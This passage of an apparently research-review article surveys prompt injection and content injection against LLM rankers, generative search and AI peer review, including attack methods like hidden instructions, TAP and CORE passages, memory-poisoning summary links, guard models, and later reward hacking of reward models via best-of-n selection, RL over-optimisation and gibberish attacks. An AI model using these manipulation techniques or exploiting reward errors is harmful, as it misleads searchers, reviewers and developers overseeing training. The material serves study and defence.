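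An experiment by Qian and colleagues with real web pages suggests the opposite. They had Llama 3 rank the top ten Google results for each of ten search queries. Then, at the end of the last-ranked page, they added an attack that redefines relevance. Across 11 wordings of the ranking prompt, the page moved up by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.8 to 2.3 places with the 70-billion-parameter model. The sample was tiny and the results varied a lot, but this is closer to a real attack than choosing among four short passages.

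Evidence from outside ranking is also mixed. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested ten models on seven language tasks, such as spam detection, and found that attacks tended to succeed more often on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63. With only ten models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

### Where the instruction stands, and how much text surrounds it

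In Qian and colleagues' pairwise ranking results, the criteria attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B 95% of the time at the end of the document and 59% at the start. This is a large exception to their description of the attacks as working equally well anywhere in a document. Yin and colleagues got almost the same two figures.

Other models showed little difference in pairwise ranking, perhaps because a prompt with only two passages contains little other text to compete with the instruction. Position mattered more in setwise ranking. Attacks at the end of the document were usually more effective, by about 20 percentage points for most Qwen3 models under the criteria attack and 10 to 20 points for Gemma 3 under the objective attack. But Qwen3-30B-A3B was more vulnerable to attacks at the start in all six combinations of format and attack.

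A real attacker might prefer the start anyway, because search systems often cut off long pages and an instruction at the end could disappear.

Longer documents seem to offer some protection. Success rates were highest on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words, lower on a collection of biomedical papers averaging 161 words, and lower again on a collection of arguments averaging 292. Yin and colleagues suggest that an instruction stands out less when more text surrounds it. However, rates were lower still on SciFact, a fact-checking collection whose documents average only 214 words. They attribute this to SciFact grading documents only as relevant or irrelevant, which gives its test cases a narrower range of relevance.

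These collections differ in subject, grading and writing style as well as length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. A better test would add the same instruction to short and long versions of the same document. The choice of collection mattered much less than the choice of model. A model's success rate on the web queries had a correlation of 0.97 with its rate on the specialised collections.

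### What happens to the search results

To measure how much the attacks damage a whole ranking, Yin and colleagues had each model rerank the top 100 BM25 results using the setwise method. They added an attack to every result that human assessors had graded irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged.

Llama-3.3-70B had the worst result. Its nDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to 0.074 under the objective attack at the end of documents, leaving almost nothing relevant in the top ten. Averaged over all 15 models and every version of the attack, nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. The attacks barely affected three of these models: the two Flan-T5 models discussed below and Gemma-3-1B, which could hardly rank to begin with. For the other 12, the average fell from 0.691 to 0.235. In 47 of their 48 tests, showing the BM25 results without using the language model would have worked better.

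Attacks at the end of documents did more damage than attacks at the start for 14 of the 15 models, by an average of 0.11 across those 14.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that larger and more capable models lose more ranking quality. This is partly because those models started with higher scores, and the attacks lowered most models to between 0.1 and 0.3. The trend is also inconsistent within model families, as Qwen3-14B lost more than Qwen3-32B.

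All these figures describe an attack on every irrelevant candidate at once. When the ranker chose the best document from a set of four, a relevant page was repeatedly compared with pages containing instructions, so it rarely moved up. A lone attacker with one page can do far less damage. Suppose a query has ten equally relevant pages in the top ten, and one irrelevant page takes first place and pushes the rest down. The attacker gets the top position, but nDCG@10 falls only from 1 to 0.78, and the searcher still gets nine relevant results.

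A lone attacker would not always reach first place. In the test with real web pages, the altered page could have climbed nine places but climbed less than five on average.

### Do encoder-decoder models resist?

In the replication, the attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time against both tested versions of Flan-T5, a family of models that Google released in 2022. The nDCG@10 of the larger version, Flan-T5-XL, stayed between 0.691 and 0.714 under attack, compared with 0.695 without it. Yin and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models' architecture and recommend models with that architecture for more secure ranking systems.

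Most current language models are decoder-only. They process the prompt and the answer as one sequence from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder lets every token in the prompt draw on every other, and its decoder then writes the answer.

The published averages aren't directly comparable. Flan-T5 gave no valid output in the listwise format, even without an attack, so its average covers eight settings, while the other models' averages cover 12. The table gives averages recalculated over the eight settings that all the models completed.

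| Model | Parameters | Published average | Average over the eight shared settings | nDCG@10 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.8B | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 50.0% | 70.2% | 0.550 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1B | 8.3% | 7.3% | 0.233 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 43.5% | 56.4% | 0.622 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 34.8% | 45.9% | 0.673 |

When the models are compared on equal terms, Flan-T5's advantage is even larger in three of the four comparisons. Each version of Flan-T5 also ranked documents better than the two decoder-only models closest to it in size, so its resistance doesn't come from an inability to rank, as Gemma-3-1B's does.

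That still doesn't show that the architecture is the cause. Flan-T5 is small and several years old, and its failure to produce a ranked list suggests that it is bad at following unfamiliar instructions. It might choose between passages well because that task resembles its training, but ignore an injected instruction because it can't carry it out. A fair test would compare an encoder-decoder model with a decoder-only model of the same size and training.

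Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder reduces "recency bias", the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes last in the prompt. But Flan-T5-Large appears to have this bias too, since attacks at the end of a document succeeded 4% to 7% of the time and those at the start less than 1%. Recency bias also can't explain why attacks at the start of a document work so well on decoder-only models in pairwise ranking.

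Other experiments suggest that encoder-decoder models are not generally immune. Parry and colleagues manipulated MonoT5, an encoder-decoder reranker, by adding words from its prompt, although those words gave it no instructions. More direct evidence comes from *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024), which reports more successful hijacks of an encoder-decoder Flan model than of the decoder-only Llama 2, and attributes Llama 2's resistance to its chat training.

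Mixture-of-experts architecture made almost no difference to how often the attacks worked. The average success rate was 85% against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and 84% against Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

### Newer models follow fewer commands but still believe false claims

Apart from Flan-T5, the models in the replication date from 2024 and 2025. The closest test of newer models is *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, by Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026). They asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked shortlists based on web pages, such as the top five restaurants in a city. This is much like listwise ranking, except that the model ranks businesses instead of documents.

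The researchers saved the pages the model had found and edited only one, to promote a business that the original answer had left out or, in one case, ranked third. Another copy of Sonnet 5 wrote the edits, with up to 20 attempts and access to the resulting ranking. It tried 23 techniques, some of which gave instructions while others made false claims about the business.

The business reached first place in half of the 124 trials with edited pages and in none of the 160 runs with unedited pages. The successful edits worked 94% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 58% of the time on Sonnet 5 when the researchers replayed them in new sessions.

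Instructions in the visible text of the page had little effect on Sonnet 5, the stronger model. On a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means a rise from the bottom of the list to the top, they averaged 0.04 against Sonnet 5 and 0.38 against Haiku 4.5. False claims in the same place, such as an invented list of the best businesses, averaged 0.92 against Sonnet 5 and 1.00 against Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the instructions and named the page they came from. Each average comes from only six trials, but the gap between instructions and false claims is very wide.

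In one trial, the attacker promoted a tour operator by editing link and image descriptions on its website. General praise earned the operator only an honourable mention. The attacker then added invented review figures in the same style as the evidence for the operator's competitors. This moved the operator up to second place, but Sonnet 5's answer described the business as "claiming" these figures. When the attacker repeated the claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list. When the attacker went back to a few well-placed claims, the operator came first, and Sonnet 5 presented the invented figures as fact.

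Training a ranker to ignore instructions in documents does not help it assess which pages are credible, because a false claim is not an instruction.

Caville and colleagues tested only two models from one company, so their results may not hold for other models. In tests where models carry out tasks with tools, newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) found that prompt injections succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5, 13% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8% against the small GPT-5-Nano. *RAISED* (2026) reports low success rates against Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, even without added defences.

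### Separating instructions from documents

Qian and colleagues recommend separating instructions from documents, which is the natural remedy if the problem is that both arrive as one stream of text. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tested any defence.

The simplest defenses change only the prompt. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* describes three: enclosing the untrusted text in delimiters, repeating the task after it, and warning the model about malicious instructions. Delimiters offer little protection if the attacker can guess them, as the quotation mark in the sous vide example shows. A random string is harder to guess, but the model might still obey the text inside it. The pairwise prompt already asks for an answer after the passages, and the attacks still worked, but that request doesn't repeat the instruction to judge by relevance.

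A more principled method uses the message roles built into AI models. System messages contain rules, user messages contain requests, and tool results contain data, such as the contents of a file. OpenAI's published rules give tool results no authority to issue instructions, so putting an untrusted document in a tool result seems safe.

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this idea on seven LLM judges. In their pairwise test, the judge chose between two chatbot answers, as a ranker might choose between two documents. The attacker replaced one answer with a text designed to win, without knowing the question or whether the text would appear as A or B. Another language model refined the text over seven rounds.

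When everything was in one user message, the attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time against any model. Moving the instructions to a system message made little difference. Presenting the answers as tool results raised the success rate for some models, from 10% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 0% to 8% for GPT-5.4. Part of the increase for Qwen3-8B may not come from the attacks, because this layout also changed its verdicts on ordinary answers.

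Across all the models and tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between prompts with and without tool results. Tool results made the judge more vulnerable in 29 and less vulnerable in one, with no clear difference in the rest. They suggest that models learn during training to trust tool results, because search results and program outputs are usually accurate.

An explicit warning sometimes helped a great deal. When GPT-5.4 marked mathematics answers as correct or incorrect, a warning in the system message cut the attack's success rate from 43% to 2%. For the same model and task, a warning combined with tool results left the rate at 63%. Warnings helped some other models much less, so a search company would have to test them on its own ranker.

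The low pairwise rates don't show that LLM rankers are now safe. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, and in the replication the objective attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. The judge in Gros and Gleave's test wrote out its reasoning and compared the attack with a good answer from a strong model. Their attack text also had to stand alone, while the objective attack was placed inside a real passage and used a marker. Any of these differences could explain why the same model looked much safer in Gros and Gleave's test.

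Another option is pointwise ranking, where an injected instruction can raise only its own document's grade. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested it.

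## Which attacks survive a complete search system

Most of the experiments described so far test one model at a time. In a system that writes answers from retrieved documents, an attacker's page has to get past three models. The retriever must pick the page from the whole collection, and the reranker must put it among the few documents that fit in the prompt. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, must then use it. A page with a 70% chance at each stage influences the answer about 34% of the time. The attacker can publish only one version of the page, so an edit that works on the generator may stop the retriever from picking the page.

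Most studies of attacks on AI recommendations skipped the stages before the generator. The researchers put the edited page directly into the generator's prompt and measured how the output changed.

### Attacks on product recommendations

Some of these attacks add optimised tokens to a product's description. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the open model Llama-2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They then used gradient-guided token swaps to build a string that made the model name a $199 machine first. The model had almost never recommended this machine before, but listed it first after 100 rounds of swaps. When they shuffled the products, however, the string raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials. Shuffling the list during optimisation as well made the string much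 more reliable.

That string was gibberish, and later methods aim for readable text. *StealthRank* (2025) adjusts the added text's embeddings, with some random noise, and then converts the result back into words. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conversion loses much of the effect. Its method, RAF, writes the text one token at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, then tests each one for its effect on the ranking and for fluency.

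Xing and colleagues compared the three methods on shuffled lists, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With RAF, the promoted coffee machine ranked between 2.4 and 3.6 on average, depending on the model. The averages were 4.3 to 7.3 for StealthRank and 5.6 to 6.5 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method. A product placed at random in a list of ten would average 5.5, so the two older methods may have had very little effect.

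Other attacks use a second language model to improve the added text, and don't need the target's weights. For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected manufacturers' product pages in 50 categories. Their attacking model wrote a passage, received the product's position in the answer, and wrote several revisions. The most successful revisions became the starting points for the next round. This method is called "tree of attacks with pruning" (TAP). The resulting passages also worked on models from the AI search company Perplexity.

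*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop called CORE. One version, CORE-reason, adds an argument for choosing the product. Another, CORE-review, adds a review by a supposed buyer who compared the product with the alternatives. These passages are content injection because they make claims rather than give instructions, although other papers group them with prompt injections.

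Jin and colleagues tested CORE on four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, always trying to promote the last of ten Amazon search results. The best version of the attack moved the product to first place 80.3% of the time, into the top three 86.6% of the time and into the top five 91.4% of the time. Without the attack, it never reached the top five. However, all ten products were already in the prompt, so the product never had to be retrieved.

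### An early test on live search engines

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked publicly available search products. They published web pages for invented cameras, some with instructions hidden in tiny white text, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden instructions and 59.4% of the time with them. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

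These tests used a real search engine, but they didn't test whether the pages could outrank others in its results. New pages about invented cameras would not have ranked highly, so Nestaas and colleagues used queries that asked for products on their own website. They also report success with queries that didn't name a website, but they didn't study how to get a page retrieved. They told Microsoft about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building additional protections, so the figures may not apply to later versions of Copilot.

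In another test, with four competing products, each seller gained by adding instructions, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all of them were recommended less often than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

### Testing all three stages

*Can It Reach the Generator?*, a 2026 study from the group that replicated the hidden-instruction attacks, tests seven attacks on complete search systems. The researchers used Amazon product data with human relevance labels and built two systems, one with BM25 as the retriever and one with BGE-large, a dense retriever. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, which passed its top five to the generator, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the generator.

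The researchers chose 200 queries for each retriever. For each query, they added the attack to the text of the product that the reranker had ranked tenth, rebuilt the search index and reran the whole system. They recorded whether the product was still among the ten retrieved, whether it reached the reranker's top five, and whether the generator recommended it.

The table shows what happens to two attacks as they pass through the system. The fixed instruction is the criteria attack described earlier, which tells the ranker to treat a marked passage as the most relevant.

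| Stage | Fixed instruction, BM25 | CORE-reason, dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Edited products | 200 | 200 |
| Retrieved | 101 (50.5%) | 197 (98.5%) |
| In the reranker's top five | 31 (15.5%) | 145 (72.5%) |
| Recommended | 24 (12.0%) | 118 (59.0%) |

The difference comes mainly from the attacks rather than the retrievers. Even with the dense retriever, the fixed instruction got only 17.5% of products recommended, while CORE-reason got 48.0% recommended with BM25.

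Most failed attacks failed before the product reached the generator. Once a product was in the top five, the generator recommended it 77% of the time with the fixed instruction and 81% of the time with CORE-reason. Picking three of the five at random would have given 60%.

For comparison, the researchers froze retrieval and put the edited product tenth in the original list of candidates, so it always reached the reranker. In the BM25 version of this test, the fixed instruction got 65% of products into the top five. In the complete system, it did so for only 31 of the 101 products that were retrieved (31%). Losing half the products at retrieval therefore explains only part of the drop.

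The rest may come from where the product appeared in the reranker's prompt. In another test, the researchers moved products with the fixed instruction from tenth place to sixth, and the share the reranker put in its top three fell from 66% to 31%. The frozen test always put the product last, where the reranker is easiest to influence, but in the complete system the product's place depended on the retriever.

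### Why retrieval stops some edits and helps others

A retriever doesn't follow instructions, so it treats a hidden command like any other text. BM25 scores each matching word lower in a longer document, and a long instruction about markers and passages adds length but few matches. In a dense retriever, the same instruction moves the document's embedding away from the query's. The edited products started near the bottom of the list, so even a small drop in score could push them off it. When the researchers attacked products in sixth place instead, the share that BM25 retrieved rose from 50.5% to 67.5%.

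CORE-reason has the opposite effect because its passages repeat the query several times. It is a more elaborate form of the query injection described earlier, which often moved a decent passage to first place. On the 55 queries used with both retrievers, the dense retriever placed CORE-reason's products about two ranks higher than BM25 did. Of the four stronger attacks, only CORE-reason did better in the complete system than with retrieval frozen, but only by about 4 percentage points.

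An attacker therefore doesn't have to choose between pleasing the retriever and persuading the generator. One passage about the searcher's question can do both.

### How much did earlier tests overstate the threat?

*Can It Reach the Generator?* concludes that earlier studies substantially overstated the danger. This is only partly right, because its main comparison is with the frozen test, which includes a reranker, whereas the earlier studies gave the products directly to the generator. The paper also includes a test like theirs. The table shows how often the generator recommended the edited product in each set-up, averaged over both retrievers.

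| Attack | Generator only | Reranker added, retrieval frozen | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| StealthRank | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

TAP lost about half its success in the complete system, but both versions of CORE did better there than with the generator alone. One reason is that the reranker moved the product towards the front of the list, where the generator is more likely to choose it. A reranker built from a language model therefore does not reliably stop these attacks and can help them.

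The generator-only test put the edited product last, which probably made the attacks look weaker. With the product in sixth place, CORE-reason succeeded 39% of the time, still below its result in the complete system.

The drop in attack success from frozen retrieval to the complete system also depends on the product's starting rank. Average success over the seven attacks fell from 30% to 23% for products that started in tenth place, but was 33% in both tests for products that started in sixth. The extra stages may therefore not reduce attack success for sellers whose products already rank fairly well.

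CORE's lower success here than in its original paper can't be attributed to retrieval either. Jin and colleagues reported that it put products in first place 80% of the time, while CORE-reason got 31% of products into the top three recommendations with the generator alone. The models, products and prompts all differed, and any of these could matter more than the missing stages.

All these figures come from one small model and one type of search. Real shops also rank products by sales, ratings and other signals that a seller can't change by editing a description, so the attacks might work less well there.

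### Optimised tokens fail even without retrieval

The paper's results don't support retrieval as the cause of the gradient-based attacks' failure, although it describes them as collapsing before they reach the generator. Retrieval removed about a quarter of the products edited with StealthRank, RAF or Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, but these attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time even with retrieval frozen.

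The researchers point out that these attacks were optimised to influence a generator, not a reranker. That could explain why the reranker demoted the products, but not why the attacks also failed when they reached the generator directly. The generator was the same Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had optimised the attacks against.

A more likely explanation is that the strings are fragile. Kumar and Lakkaraju's original string often stopped working when the products changed order, and a string may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. The Amazon listings were real and varied, unlike the short fictitious ones in the original experiments. The researchers also ran Kumar and Lakkaraju's method for 1,000 optimisation rounds instead of 2,000 to save computing time, although a check on 50 queries found little improvement after 1,000.

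We therefore can't tell from this study whether retrieval would stop an optimised string that did work on the generator. The adversarial passages of Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, show that gradient methods can get text retrieved when the attacker optimises for retrieval.

### Guards that flag edited documents

A search company could also use a guard, a model that flags suspicious text before it reaches the ranker or generator. The researchers tested three ready-made guards and measured each one's F1 score, which combines the share of attacked products that the guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

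Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta that detects prompt injections, scored 95.6% on the fixed instruction and 80.6% on Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings, but 0.5% or less on the three strongest attacks, TAP and both versions of CORE. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard mainly look for harmful content. On both versions of CORE, Llama Guard 4 scored about 11% and Qwen3Guard about 1%. Low scores are expected here because a glowing review of a coffee machine is neither harmful nor an instruction.

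The researchers then fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on attacked and clean products from 104 queries. On new queries, with equal numbers of attacked and clean products, its average F1 rose to 96.9%. It did worst on RAF, detecting about 85% of the attacked products.

When only about one product in ten was attacked, the average F1 fell to 81.2%. The guard still caught most attacks, but about 29% of the products it flagged were clean, compared with about 3% in the balanced test, because there were more clean products to flag by mistake.

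The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard. They trained it on examples of all seven attacks and tested it on the same seven, so the scores show only that it can recognise the kinds of attack it was trained on. CORE's passages follow a template with similar headings, which may be what the guard detects. An attacker could change the template, or use the guard's verdict as feedback when refining the text.

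The clean examples were the same products before the attack, so the test also doesn't show whether the guard can tell a dishonest review from an honest one. A shop that used the guard might flag sellers who just write a lot about their products.

### Attempts to influence AI systems on the web

People have begun trying these methods outside the laboratory, though there is much more evidence of attempts than of success. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Some were meant to improve a reputation or influence hiring software, but others were pranks or attempts to keep AI companies from using a site's content. Most of the instructions came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page's code that visitors don't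 see.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. Keeping the page's structure lowered the rate. These results suggest that most instructions now on the web are much weaker than the best laboratory attacks.

The retrained Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged roughly 3% of clean products in the balanced test. With injections this rare, a guard that wrongly flagged 3% of clean pages would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every page with an injection.

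In April 2026, Google reported similar findings from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some businesses had planted instructions telling AI assistants to promote them, and at least one set of instructions appeared to come from an automated marketing tool. Google described the attempts as unsophisticated. It also found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. That category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, so the rise isn't evidence that ranking manipulation is growing.

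Some companies bypass the search stages. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic over 60 days. The links appeared as buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this to its memory, it could favour the company in later recommendations without retrieving the company's page again. Microsoft showed the method working with an invented website, but said its effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations changed.

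Scammers have targeted automated ad review as well. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 found the page in December 2025 and called it the first known real-world case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system.

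### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

Scientific papers provide some of the clearest cases, because their authors are named and have an obvious interest in the result. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts posted online. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts. Some asked only for a positive review, while others gave the reviewer a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

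The paper rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have asked for something harmless and easy to spot, such as an unusual word in the review.

Such text has also got past journals' checks. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that prompts for AI reviewers had appeared in published papers. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper containing instructions to write a positive review. The authors confirmed inserting the text, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). But publication alone doesn't show that the instructions worked, since human reviewers might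 have accepted the paper anyway.

Authors may not need hidden instructions to raise an AI reviewer's rating. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) used AI to reword papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. On a 10-point scale, it raised the average rating by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and required no knowledge of which model would write the review.

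The success rate rose above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejecting. Some of this may be chance, because a paper with an unusually low first score tends to score higher the second time even without changes. Still, rewording would be much harder to police than hidden text, because a journal can search a manuscript for white text or instructions to a reviewer, while a reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing.

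## Why optimising against a reward model finds its errors

An author may deliberately reword an abstract to get a higher score from an AI reviewer, but AI training can exploit a reward model's errors without anyone intending it. Some responses get the highest scores because they are good and others because the model overrates them, and any process that searches for high scores will find both.

### Selecting the highest score

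Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Suppose a reward model scores nearly all of a policy's responses sensibly but wrongly gives one in 1,000 a top score. A single draw has a 0.1% chance of being overrated. Best-of-16 picks an overrated response whenever the 16 include at least one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. For best-of-1,000, it is 63%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and a test on a few hundred responses would probably miss the error.

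KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output away from the original policy. For each response, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become, then averages this over the responses the new policy gives. The usual formula for best-of-n, with natural logarithms, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Many papers treated this as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in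 n draws, as with most long answers.

The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same value whether the winning responses are excellent or worthless.

### Training goes further than selection

Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its updates build on one another. As the policy produces more overrated responses, training reinforces them more often, so responses that started out as one in a million can end up as most of the output.

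Developers often restrain this with a KL penalty. The policy then maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known result about the best possible policy for this objective: each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ).

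Suppose overrated responses are still one in 1,000, and each scores 5 points more than the other responses, which all have the same score. With λ = 1, each overrated response becomes 148 times more likely relative to the others, and together they make up 13% of the output. With λ = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 and they make up 96%.

As the penalty shrinks, the weight on each reward error grows exponentially, but the total loss levels off once errors make up all of the output, as they nearly do in this example. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially, which is not strictly correct.

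### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

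The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt, and drawing more would make the selected responses worse.

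Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held in a new test up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Random noise alone can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for luck, but true quality still rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score. For true quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is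 always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent this rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

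Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on summarising and safety. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum reward at each level of KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. However, getting near the limit at the high end took almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is too much computation for normal use.

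They also corrected the common rule of thumb that the reward being optimised grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The rule is exact when rewards are normally distributed, but they give a different formula for the general case.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

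√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

If the rule is right, preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. The rule also implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point only very slowly as data is added, in line with log M.

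The mathematical argument assumes that the developer chooses in advance which responses to compare, without knowing anything about their quality. It therefore doesn't cover new feedback on the policy's latest responses.

### Reward models that agree on tests and disagree in use

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* why testing a reward model on held-out human comparisons is not enough to catch a bad one. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

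On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as RLHF changed the policy.

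Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The preference data leaves many ways of scoring unfamiliar text open, and accidents of training decide between them.

Several of the 16 responses may be about equally good, so reward models can choose different ones without making a mistake. The scores that other reward models give each model's top choice are better evidence of error. These scores were lower than the choosing model's own, and the gap was larger when the other models came from a different pretraining run. A high score therefore partly reflects quirks of one model, and partly quirks it shares with others from the same pretraining run.

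### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested how far a reward model's scores can depart from sense. They trained a policy to attack a reward model using only the scores it returned. Adv-RM, an earlier method of this kind, produced readable text. An ordinary policy almost never writes gibberish, so reinforcement learning has little chance to discover that some gibberish scores well. The new method, TOMPA, gets around this by scrambling the policy's output:

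1. The policy reads an ordinary prompt and writes a response of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. Software replaces every token with another according to a fixed table, so that "dog" might always become "invoice".
3. The reward model scores the scrambled text as an answer to the original prompt.
4. Training makes the policy's original tokens more likely if the scrambled version scored above the average of eight responses to the same prompt.

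The researchers made the table in two ways. One was to shuffle the vocabulary at random. The other was to take the token numbers produced by one language model and look them up in the vocabulary of another, which numbers its tokens differently.

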